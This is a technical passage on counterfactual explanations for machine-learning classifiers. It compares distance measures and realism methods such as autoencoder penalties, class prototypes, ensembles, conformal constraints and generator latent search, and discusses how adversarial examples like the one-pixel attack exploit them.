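Suppose a new applicant earns £34,000, has £7,000 saved and has a default on her record. The bank's model refuses her, but would approve her after any one of three changes: £5,000 more in savings, £6,000 more income together with £3,000 more savings, or the removal of the default.

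The first change has a distance of 5/3, or about 1.7. The second has a distance of 6/6 + 3/3 = 2, so the search selects the first. But everyone in the table with at least £10,000 saved earned at least £40,000, so an applicant with £12,000 saved on an income of £34,000 is less like these people than one with £10,000 saved on £40,000. The less typical profile gets the smaller distance because the measure counts changes in income and savings separately, even though the two tend to rise together.

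Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat features as independent. They defend this by noting that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one field need not come with a mistake in another. They add that an accurate causal model of measurements such as age, body-mass index and number of pregnancies would be very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. The defence is good for checking records but weaker for advice, because someone who acts on a counterfactual has to achieve all its feature values together.

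The third change has no usable distance, because the MAD of the default column is zero. Removing the default means dividing 1 by 0, and leaving it alone means dividing 0 by 0. This happens with any yes-or-no feature where more than half the people share an answer. Wachter and colleagues give no rule for it. If a programmer replaces the zero with 1, removing the default has a distance of 1 and becomes the nearest counterfactual. If she uses the standard deviation, about 0.35 here, the distance is about 2.9 and the savings change is nearest again. If she freezes the feature, the search can never produce a counterfactual that removes the default, even if the bank recorded it by mistake and it was the sole reason for the refusal.

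A feature's absence from a counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about protected attributes such as race. The same model scored all the law students, but when race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search changed race only for black students.

### A distance derived from the joint distribution

Williams and colleagues deal with correlated features by changing the assumption about where counterfactuals come from. They treat the original input and the counterfactual as a pair drawn from the same population. For normally distributed data with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the pair follows

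$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\x'\end{bmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(\begin{bmatrix}\mu\\\mu\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma&\alpha\Sigma\\\alpha\Sigma&\Sigma\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how alike the two must be. At 1 the counterfactual equals the original, and at 0 the two are unrelated members of the population. Once $x$ is known, the standard rule for normal distributions turns this into a penalty on $x'$:

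$$\frac{(x'-c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-c)}{1-\alpha^2},\qquad c=\mu+\alpha(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the penalty small for a change that follows the correlations in the data and large for one that goes against them. The loan applicant's income and savings equal the averages in the table, so $c$ is her own position. With only those two features, which have a correlation of about 0.86, the square root of the penalty is 3.2 times as large for the savings change alone as for the combined change. The weighted L1 distance ranked the two changes in the opposite order.

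Williams and colleagues also limit what a person can change. To hold a feature such as race fixed, they make its values in the original and the counterfactual perfectly correlated. A credit score changes only when other things change, so they work out the other features first and predict the score from them with a linear model. Holding a feature fixed can be impossible when features are strongly correlated. If income had to stay fixed in the loan example, no distribution with the required correlations would exist for $\alpha$ below about 0.47.

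The penalty also has weaknesses. It is lowest at $c$, which lies between the original input and the average of the population. For the past applicant who earned £22,000 and had £4,000 saved, with $\alpha$ at 0.8, the profile with the lowest penalty has an income of £24,400 and savings of £4,600, whatever the bank would decide about it. The average also includes people whom the bank refused, so a profile can be typical of the population without being typical of those approved. And if the population forms two separate groups, a single normal distribution fitted to both can peak in the empty space between them. A search could exploit that gap much as it exploits the empty regions under L2.

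### L0 distance and the one-pixel attack

L0 counts the features that changed:

$$d(x,x')=\text{the number of features } k \text{ for which } x'_k\neq x_k.$$

Minimising the number of changed features gives the shortest list of changes, which is easy to read out to an applicant. But this measure ignores the size of each change, so a raise of £1,000 and a raise of £1 million both count as one. The count also stays flat under small adjustments and then jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

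Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, pushed L0 to its limit on images. They looked for the single-pixel change $e$ that most raises the probability of a chosen wrong class:

$$\max_{e}\; f_{\text{target}}(x+e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|e\|_0\le 1,$$

where the count is in pixels. Their method, differential evolution, needs no gradients. It starts with 400 candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour. In every round it combines existing candidates at random into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it does better. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

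The success rate varied widely with the images. On a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 64% to 73% of images, across three networks. But that version includes images that someone had already blurred, rotated or speckled with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, where Su and colleagues also restricted the attack further, the rates were 23% to 35%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the rate was 16% for the one network they tested. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the ImageNet images they used had 51,529.

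Each successful one-pixel attack makes the smallest change possible under L0. A person can usually see the altered pixel and describe it exactly, but learns nothing from it about what makes a picture a dog or a ship. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) adds that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Switching from L2 to L0 may therefore only change which networks produce meaningless counterfactuals.

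### Edit distance for text

Edit distance extends counting to text. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ units of one text and the first $j$ of the other, where a unit may be a word or a letter. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two units differ and 0 if they match. The starting values are $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$.

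An early method of this kind, by Martens and Provost, removes words from web pages until a classifier stops labelling them "adult". Wachter and colleagues cite it as close to their own work, but note that it does not extend easily even to adding words. Such edits can go wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a health page "adult" because it contains the sentence "Learn how to check your breasts for lumps", and any edit that removes the word "breasts" changes the label.

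| Edited sentence | Word edits | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how to check your for lumps | 1 | 8 |
| Learn how to check your beasts for lumps | 1 | 1 |
| Learn how to check your neck for lumps | 1 | 6 |

The broken sentence, the absurd one and the natural one all differ from the original by the same number of words, but the absurd sentence differs by far the fewest characters. The deletion is still useful because it shows which word was responsible and exposes the classifier's mistake. However, if few sentences in the training pages were missing a noun, the classifier's response may be partly an accidental effect of the gap. Trying several natural replacements would show whether the word itself mattered.

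### Distances between network features

For images, a common alternative is to pass both pictures through a trained network and compare its internal activations, or features. The simplest version is $d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$, where $\phi$ gives the features. The features are meant to capture shapes and textures, whereas L2 distance on raw pixels compares each pixel separately.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. In the notation of Kettunen and colleagues, it is

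$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat x^l_{ij}-\hat y^l_{ij})\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat x^l_{ij}$ is the list of features at position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgments of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to the original. Their dataset has about 484,000 such judgments.

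LPIPS predicts human similarity judgments better than L2 does. Kettunen and colleagues give scores of about 69% and 70% for two versions of LPIPS, 63% for L2, and 73.9% for people. But people judged patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, with distortions such as noise, blur, compression and the artefacts of image-processing software. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than what the picture showed. People weren't asked which of two edits made an unsmiling face smile, so good agreement on distortions like blur is weak evidence of how LPIPS ranks counterfactuals.

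The features also come from the kind of network that adversarial examples fool. Kettunen and colleagues used 30 photographs to show that attacks can make LPIPS distances either too small or too large. In one attack, they added slight noise to a photograph, recorded the LPIPS distance, and then moved the photograph as far as they could towards a completely different picture without exceeding that distance. The result looked very different from the original and was, on average, 16.2 times as far from it in L2 as the noisy copy was. In the opposite attack, a change that was small in L2 raised the LPIPS distance to 3.1 times the average distance between unrelated photographs.

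The first attack works because LPIPS barely responds to some changes. Kettunen and colleagues measured its response to small changes to ten test images and found that it varied with the direction of the change by a factor of about 112 million. The response grows with the square of the change's size, so a change in the least sensitive direction can be roughly 10,000 times larger than one in the most sensitive direction and still produce the same LPIPS distance. An optimiser will find the insensitive directions, which is why Kettunen and colleagues warn that using a similarity measure as a training objective can produce nonsensical results.

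Three projects tried to harden these measures:

- E-LPIPS, by Kettunen and colleagues, averages LPIPS over random shifts, flips, colour changes and reductions in size, and compares more layers. An edit that hides from the network in one version of the picture tends to show up in another.
- R-LPIPS, which Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, introduced, refits the LPIPS weights on adversarially altered patches.
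- LipSim, which Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, introduced, limits how fast the features can change. It learns to imitate DreamSim, a measure that combines the features of three large image networks.

| Hardened measure | Test | Ordinary measure | Hardened measure's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-LPIPS | L2 change possible within a small fixed distance, relative to a noisy copy | 16.2 (LPIPS) | 3.0 |
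| R-LPIPS | Agreement with people on distortions made by neural networks, before and after attack | 83.5%, then 68.4% (LPIPS) | 83.0%, then 74.8% |
| LipSim | Agreement with people, before and after an attack of L2 size 2 | 96.2%, then 0.9% (DreamSim) | 85.6%, then 72.2% |

The E-LPIPS result matters most for generating counterfactuals. A search that minimises distance exploits changes whose measured distance is too low, and only the E-LPIPS test measures how large such changes can get. The other two tests favour measures whose output stays steady when someone adds faint noise to a picture.

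That steadiness makes faint noise cheap. LipSim guarantees that

$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)|\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

Setting $y=x$ shows that the distance between an image and its changed version is never greater than the L2 length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$. This is correct for a model of eyesight, since an invisible change should count as small. But adversarial attacks also use invisible changes, so even a distance that agreed perfectly with human vision would let a pixel-by-pixel search return an adversarial example at a distance of almost zero from the original.

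Hardening LPIPS into R-LPIPS did not stop attacks in Ghazanfari and colleagues' tests. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist perceptual attacks, keeping every altered image within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5. The stronger of their two attacks cut the classifiers' accuracy to 0.0% and 0.2%, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% when the limit was in LPIPS, and they describe the changes as invisible. The two limits may not be equally strict, because R-LPIPS tends to give lower values for the same change.

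### Whether a better distance is enough

These results bear on a dispute about what separates an explanation from an attack. Wachter and colleagues argue that attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many inputs, and produce images outside the space of real ones, which do not describe possible worlds. On this view, a suitable distance measure restricted to possible inputs should yield explanations. They are more cautious about photographs, for which they think counterfactuals will not be reliable until researchers can better characterise real images.

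Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that most attacks spread their changes thinly, and that this makes them poor explanations. They deny that changing only a few inputs is enough, and the one-pixel attack is their counterexample. They overstate its reach when they write that one pixel suffices in the majority of cases, which holds only for the Kaggle images. Their argument needs only some cases, however, and the original CIFAR-10 supplies plenty. (Wachter and colleagues cite the same attack in a footnote to their remarks on distance, without discussing the difficulty it raises.)

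Browne and Swift also reject the appeal to possible worlds. People see manipulated images every day, and some adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. This shows that such images can exist, but not that they resemble ordinary members of the class, as a counterfactual must.

They argue that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. The mathematics is the same for pixels as for incomes and grades, but a person can reason about an income. Telling someone that a picture counts as a "building" because of how red one pixel is doesn't help. They would prefer to describe changes in a network's internal features. For example, an explanation could say that more activity in a unit that responds to hubcaps would have changed the label from "building" to "car". In 2020 few internal units had such clear meanings, and one known unit responded to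 cats, foxes and cars.

Meaningful features make a counterfactual readable but not necessarily realistic. Anyone can understand the features in the counterfactuals about a law student with a grade-point average of 8.4 and a borrower who invents two pets. Browne and Swift's account explains why the one-pixel change is meaningless to a person, but not what is wrong with these two examples.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree that staying among realistic images is not enough, because some adversarial examples are also realistic. But they argue that a distance measure can separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Theirs compares images using several layers of a robust model, trained so that small adversarial changes do not alter its output. They use this distance in PCG, a method that optimises a path of images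 from the original to the counterfactual.

PCG was compared with four other methods on photographs of animals. All five methods search the codes of an image generator. Two of the others are REVISE, which penalises pixel distance, and RSGD-C, which takes its distance rule from the last layer of the classifier it is explaining. The table gives the average distance from the original image to the counterfactual for these two and PCG, measured with networks that took no part in the search.

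| Method | Pixel L2 | Standard network's features | Robust model's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

REVISE does best by pixel distance, yet Zaher and colleagues judge all the REVISE results they picture to be adversarial. RSGD-C's counterfactuals are nearly as close to the original as PCG's when distance is measured with a standard network's features, but more than five times as far away as PCG's when it is measured with the robust model's features. This is direct evidence that a counterfactual search can exploit an ordinary classifier's features, and that measuring distance with a robust model can reveal it.

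The comparison is weaker evidence that the distance alone solves the problem. PCG also starts from a real example of the target class, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance. A separate model scored the results, but it is the same kind of robust model as the one PCG optimised. All the methods also search through a generator, which restricts the images they can produce. A search over raw pixels would not be restricted this way, and the R-LPIPS attacks suggest that it could still find invisible changes at a small robust distance. Zaher and colleagues themselves claim that a robust distance works when the search is "guided appropriately", and on this evidence the guidance is essential.

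For a practitioner, the choice comes down to which failures the data make likely and which of them another check will catch.

| Measure | Blind spot | Typical exploit | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Units, correlations, image structure | Faint changes spread over every pixel; impossible values in tables | Features on a common scale, with limits on their values |
| L1 divided by MAD | Correlations; features with zero MAD | One feature moves without those that normally accompany it | Checking a person's record for errors |
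| Joint-distribution distance | Separate groups in the data; the target class | A profile near the population average that is untypical of approved cases | Correlated numerical features that are roughly normally distributed |
| L0 | Size of each change | One pixel or one extreme value | Short lists of meaningful features, with limits on their values |
| Edit distance | Grammar and meaning | A missing word or a one-letter change | Finding the word responsible, followed by natural replacements |
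| LPIPS and other standard features | Directions to which the network barely responds | Large visible changes that count as small | Comparing distortions such as blur and noise |
| Robust or hardened features | Invisible changes, which correctly count as small | Adversarial noise, if the search can alter single pixels | Image searches restricted to realistic pictures |

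## Keeping the search close to real data

A distance measure compares the changed input only with the original, so a small distance doesn't show that the changed input resembles a real case of the target class. Some methods bring real data into the search by adding a realism term to the objective, constraining the result, or searching only among inputs that a generator can produce.

### Counterfactuals cut off from the training data

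A lending model can approve applicants in a small pocket of a region where it otherwise refuses everyone, even though nobody in its training data falls there. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes such artefacts to overfitting and excessive generalisation. A counterfactual inside the pocket is valid and may be very close to the applicant, but no real approval supports it.

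Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual $e$ is justified if a continuous path $h$ joins it to a training example $a$ that the classifier labels correctly, and the prediction never changes along the way:

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1].$$

A program can't check every point on a path, so it looks for a chain of sampled points in which each is close to the next and all have the same prediction.

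To find out how common the problem is, Laugel and colleagues drew a ball around each test input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They sampled many points in the ball and grouped those the model assigned to that class into connected clusters. If a cluster did not connect to any correctly classified training example, even when they widened the region, they counted its points as unjustified. They then ran three counterfactual generators on the inputs for which more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. HCLS looks for the most confident prediction within a distance limit, Growing Spheres for the nearest point by L2 distance, and LORE for the fewest changed features.

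| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified points nearby | HCLS, unjustified | Growing Spheres, unjustified | LORE, unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

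The last three columns cover only the riskiest inputs, so the rate over all inputs is probably lower. Growing Spheres has the highest or joint-highest rate in every row, which fits the earlier argument that minimising distance leads a search to whatever odd region is nearest.

Connection to real data is a weak requirement, however. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because everything on one side of a flat boundary is connected. In the 10,000-pixel portrait example, a straight line runs from the faintly altered portrait to any correctly labelled smiling one, and the label stays "smiling" along the whole line, so the adversarial image counts as justified. Laugel and colleagues expected this, and mention early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to satisfy their definition. Their test finds isolated pockets in tables with few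 columns, but finding adversarial examples requires a stricter test.

### Autoencoder terms

A stricter requirement is that the counterfactual itself lie near real data. One way to measure this uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. It rebuilds inputs like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error is a rough measure of distance from the data manifold. Dhurandhar and colleagues added this error to the counterfactual objective in 2018:

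$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss on the prediction, and $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

The portrait example, in which real portraits vary in only 100 of the 10,000 directions, shows how large $\gamma$ may have to be. We assume that the autoencoder removes exactly the part of a change that lies outside those 100 directions, leave out the L1 term, and require the score to rise by 1. With $\gamma$ at 1, the best solution gets 98% of that rise from changes outside those directions. With $\gamma$ at 100 it still gets about half, and with $\gamma$ at 10,000 about 1%. A larger penalty reduces exploitation, but some remains at any finite weight.

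The autoencoder term has another weakness, which a larger weight does not fix. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a handwritten 5 that a search with this term altered until the classifier labelled it a 3. The autoencoder rebuilt the altered image as a clear 5, so the image was close to real data, but to real 5s rather than real 3s. The paper gives a similar example with house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone raises the valuation above that. The altered house is not far from houses in general, but its floor area is still that of a cheaper house.

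### Class prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a term that pulls the search towards a particular class. They run the classifier on a sample of training data and sort the inputs by predicted class. For each class, they take the $K$ inputs whose codes are nearest to the code of the original, and average those codes to get a prototype. The search picks the nearest prototype of another class, $p_j$, and adds

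$$L_{\text{proto}}=\theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x')-p_j\|_2^2,$$

where ENC is the half of the autoencoder that produces the codes and $\theta$ is a weight. For tables, where an encoder may be unavailable, the prototype is a nearby training example of the other class, and the distance is in the original features.

On MNIST, they set $K$ to 5 and generated 1,500 counterfactuals with each version of the objective. The last column gives IM1, a realism score (lower is better) that compares how well an autoencoder trained on the target class and one trained on the original class reconstruct each counterfactual.

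| Terms in the objective, besides distance | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction loss, prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype only | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 |

The prototype improved realism more than the autoencoder term did, and adding the autoencoder term to it made the score slightly worse. The prototype also led to larger changes than the plain objective, which gave the sparsest results. On a table of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, the prototype cut IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. It also tended to change related measurements together, such as the mean and the worst radius of the nuclei. The weighted L1 distance doesn't favour changing related features together, which is why minimising it produced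 the savings increase without the income increase that usually goes with it.

In the last row of the table, the search uses the classifier only to check whether the prediction has changed, and doesn't follow the classifier's gradient. This saves a lot of computation when the gradient is unavailable, because estimating it for one MNIST image takes 1,568 model calls per step. But the direction of the change comes from the data and the encoder, so the result may include differences between 5s and 3s that the classifier ignores. Someone reading the result as an explanation would give those differences too much weight.

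The prototypes also depend on the classifier's labels. If it misclassifies ten of the 8s in the sample as 3s, those ten are likely to be among the nearest "3s" to another 8. With $K$ at 5, they could supply the whole prototype, and the search would then move toward a misclassified 8. If true labels are available, a practitioner can avoid this by building prototypes only from correctly classified examples.

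### Using the classifier's uncertainty

Autoencoders need training and upkeep, and they may model a dataset badly. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, try to get realism from the classifier itself. They want $x'$ to be likely among real cases of the target class $y'$, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

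$$p(x'\mid y')\ \propto\ p(y'\mid x')\,p(x').$$

The classifier's output estimates the first factor. For the second, they use epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and tends to grow away from that data. They also want to avoid aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous cases, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

To estimate both, Schut and colleagues train several networks from different random starts and average their predicted probabilities. The average is confident only if the networks are each confident and agree. If one network in ten gives the target class a probability of 0.99 and the other nine give it 0.01, the average is about 0.11. They prove that an input that minimises the prediction loss also minimises entropy, their measure of total uncertainty. They therefore drop the separate realism term and minimise the prediction loss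 alone.

The objective has no distance term either. Instead, the search procedure keeps the change small. At each step it changes the feature with the largest gradient by a fixed amount, and it stops when the average confidence passes a threshold. The procedure is a modified version of an adversarial attack called JSMA.

Averaging also weakens the gradient in directions that training leaves free, because each network starts with different random weights there. In the portrait example, the classifier's gradient has length 0.1 inside the data and 0.995 outside. If the outside part consists entirely of leftover initial weights, averaging ten such classifiers shrinks it to about 0.31 and leaves the inside part unchanged. The adversarial outside part is still three times as long as the useful inside part, and making the two equal would take about a hundred classifiers. Deep networks may not follow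 this calculation. In Schut and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the gain in realism levelled off after about ten networks.

| Data | Score | JSMA attack | Prototypes | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IM1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| | L1 distance | 14.4 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| Breast tumours | IM1 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| | L1 distance | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | IM1 | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
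| | L1 distance | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

The ensemble has the best realism score on all three datasets. The prototype results are harder to interpret. On the tumour data, the prototype method scores 2.81, about three times the 0.94 that Van Looveren and Klaise reported for it. Schut and colleagues chose the target digit at random on MNIST, which is harder than moving to the nearest class, but the tumour data have only two classes, so this can't explain the gap there. An adversarial attack and a method designed for realism also have almost the same IM1 on MNIST, which is odd and may be partly due to the score itself.

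The search relies heavily on having several networks to keep it close to real data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown with adversarial digits that a single network can be wrong with over 96% confidence. When Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the greedy search with one network instead of an ensemble in *CONFEX*, the search had the worst realism score on California housing data of any method they tried.

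### Conformal constraints

CONFEX replaces the ensemble with conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a set of possible labels to each input. The method needs a calibration set, which consists of real cases with known labels that the classifier did not train on. For each case and label, a score measures how badly the label fits the classifier's output:

$$s(x,y)=\max_{k\neq y} l_k(x)-l_y(x),$$

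where $l_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$. The next step is to compute this for the true label of every calibration case and find the threshold $q$ that, say, 90% of the results do not exceed. The prediction set of a new input contains every label whose score is at most $q$. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

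CONFEX looks for the nearest input whose prediction set contains the target class and nothing else:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \{y: s(x',y)\le q\}=\{y^+\}.$$

With two classes and one fixed threshold, this amounts to requiring more confidence. If $q$ is 2, the raw score for approval must exceed the one for refusal by more than 2, which means a predicted probability above 88%. An adversarial example can meet this requirement. The 90% guarantee does not help, because it covers inputs drawn at random from real data, not inputs chosen by a search.

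Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore compute a separate threshold for each candidate, using only the calibration cases near it. Their formula gives each of the $k$ neighbours a weight of $1/(k+1)$ and assigns the remaining weight to an infinite score. At 90% coverage, the threshold is finite only if the candidate has at least nine neighbours, and at 99% it needs 99. An infinite threshold puts every label in the set, so the search has to reject any candidate in an empty region of the input space. Solving this version exactly is slow, so their CONFEX-Tree method divides the calibration data into small boxes in advance and stores one threshold for each.

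This method is also one of the few that use true labels. If the classifier is often wrong about the people near a candidate, their scores are high, which raises the threshold and makes the set likely to contain both labels.

The guarantee is still an average over a neighbourhood, though, so a search can find exceptions. Suppose that twenty calibration cases lie near a candidate, all of them refusals that the classifier predicts correctly with a gap of 3 between the raw scores. The threshold is then −3. If the classifier approves the candidate with a gap of 3, the prediction set is "approve" and the candidate satisfies the constraint, although none of the nearby cases belongs to the approved class. An adversarial example looks like this sharp, confident reversal among real cases of the other class, and the constraint makes such reversals harder to find but does not rule them out.

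Bilkhoo and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals per method and dataset, and repeated this once. The table shows two of their four datasets, with a small neural network as the classifier. Their realism score depends on how isolated a counterfactual is from real members of the target class, and higher is better. "Exact nearest input" uses the same solver as CONFEX but leaves out the conformal constraint. ECCCo is an earlier method that penalises large prediction sets instead of forbidding them.

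| Method | California housing: distance | Realism | German Credit: distance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest input | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Greedy search, one network | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| CONFEX, one threshold | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

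The version with one threshold gives results no more realistic than the exact nearest input, as we would expect if it only requires more confidence. Local thresholds make the results much more realistic, but the comparison somewhat favours CONFEX-Tree because Bilkhoo and colleagues report its results at the neighbourhood size that gave the best realism score.

The first two rows are relevant to the earlier claim that more optimisation can make a counterfactual worse. On California housing, the exact solver found closer but less realistic inputs than Wachter's gradient search. The realism gap of 0.09 is larger than the reported spread of either result (0.04 and 0.07), though not by much. The gap is wider on German Credit, but Wachter's method failed to change the prediction in 16% of cases there. Those failures also explain how its distance could be lower than the exact minimum.

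CONFEX suits tabular data and small models. Its exact solver does not handle very large networks well, and the method needs labelled data that can be set aside for calibration. It also needs a sensible neighbourhood size. Bilkhoo and colleagues checked real test cases and found that none qualified at 99% coverage when the neighbourhoods were small.

### Searching a generator's codes

For images, the usual approach is to change what the search can reach. The search adjusts a generator's code instead of the pixels. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2019, works as follows:

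1. Train a generator $G$ on real data, together with an encoder that finds a code for a given input.
2. Encode the original input to get a starting code $z$.
3. Decode $z$, pass the result to the classifier, and compute the prediction loss plus the distance from the original.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to $z$, adjust $z$, and return to step 3 until the prediction changes and the total stops falling.
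5. Decode the final code to obtain the counterfactual.

The objective is the familiar one with $G(z)$ in place of $x'$:

$$\min_z\ \lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(z)),y'\big)+d\big(x,G(z)\big).$$

If the generator produces only faces, the search cannot return a face covered in static. Schut and colleagues point out that the results share the generator's flaws, such as blur. Newer versions use stronger generators, and *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) searches the latent space of large pretrained image models to keep high-resolution counterfactuals near the data manifold.

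REVISE still measures distance in pixels. It searches the faces that the generator can produce for the one that the classifier labels "smiling" and that differs least from the original, pixel by pixel. Metric exploitation therefore remains possible within the generator's images, and Zaher and colleagues judged the REVISE images shown in their paper to be adversarial.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) leave out the distance term in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. They start from the original's code and follow the gradient that raises the target class's score until the classifier is very confident. Only the starting point and the geometry of the codes keep the result similar to the original. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so each input has exactly one code and nearby codes give nearby inputs. A normalizing flow, a generator built from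 invertible steps, has this property exactly. Dombrowski and colleagues also use generators that have it only approximately.

The argument that this favours realistic changes starts from the chain rule. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the picture by

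$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^\top\nabla f.$$

The generator's scaling applies twice to each step, so a direction in which it varies the picture a hundred times less gets a step ten thousand times smaller. In the portrait example, the pixel gradient is about ten times longer outside the data than inside. Suppose the generator stretches codes by 1 in the 100 realistic directions and by 0.01 in the rest. The realistic part of the gradient keeps its length of 0.1, while the rest shrinks from 0.995 to about 0.0001, so the step is almost entirely realistic. The order of the distances also changes, because the faint adversarial edit is 1 away from the original in pixels but about 99 away in codes, while the shortest realistic change is 10 away in both. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) uses differential geometry to make precise the link between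 following a gradient in a flow's codes and following it on the data manifold.

The argument assumes that the generator has learned which directions are realistic. A poorly trained generator may stretch the wrong directions, and the formula would then amplify them. The argument also assumes small steps, because $J$ changes as the code moves.

Even with a perfect flow, the method discourages unrealistic changes but doesn't rule them out. A flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixels, and the flow can produce the adversarial portrait too. If the classifier responded more than ten thousand times as strongly outside the data as inside, the search would still leave the data. A generator with short codes cannot produce most unrealistic pictures, but it may also be unable to reproduce the original, in which case the explanation starts from a slightly different face.

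The same scaling can suppress changes that matter. Suppose a small lesion distinguishes two diagnoses, and scans vary a tenth as much in that feature as in overall brightness. If the classifier responds equally to both, the step in the lesion is a hundred times smaller than the step in brightness. The resulting counterfactual will look realistic and may point a doctor to the wrong feature.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

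All these methods treat closeness to real data as protection against adversarial results. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested how far that holds in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They first confirmed that ordinary attacks leave the data manifold. To know exactly where the manifold was, they built the FONTS dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, slanted, resized and rotated at random. For each adversarial image, they then searched for the closest image this process could produce. The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold.

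Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold. The loss cannot rise much along the manifold, so its gradient points away from the manifold, in the same directions that training does not constrain. This suggests that a search over pixels will move away from the data by default.

They then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. By their definition, a changed input $\tilde x$ is one if the classifier no longer gives it the label $y$ although $y$ is still the most probable true label:

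$$f(\tilde x)\neq y,\qquad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for all } y'\neq y.$$

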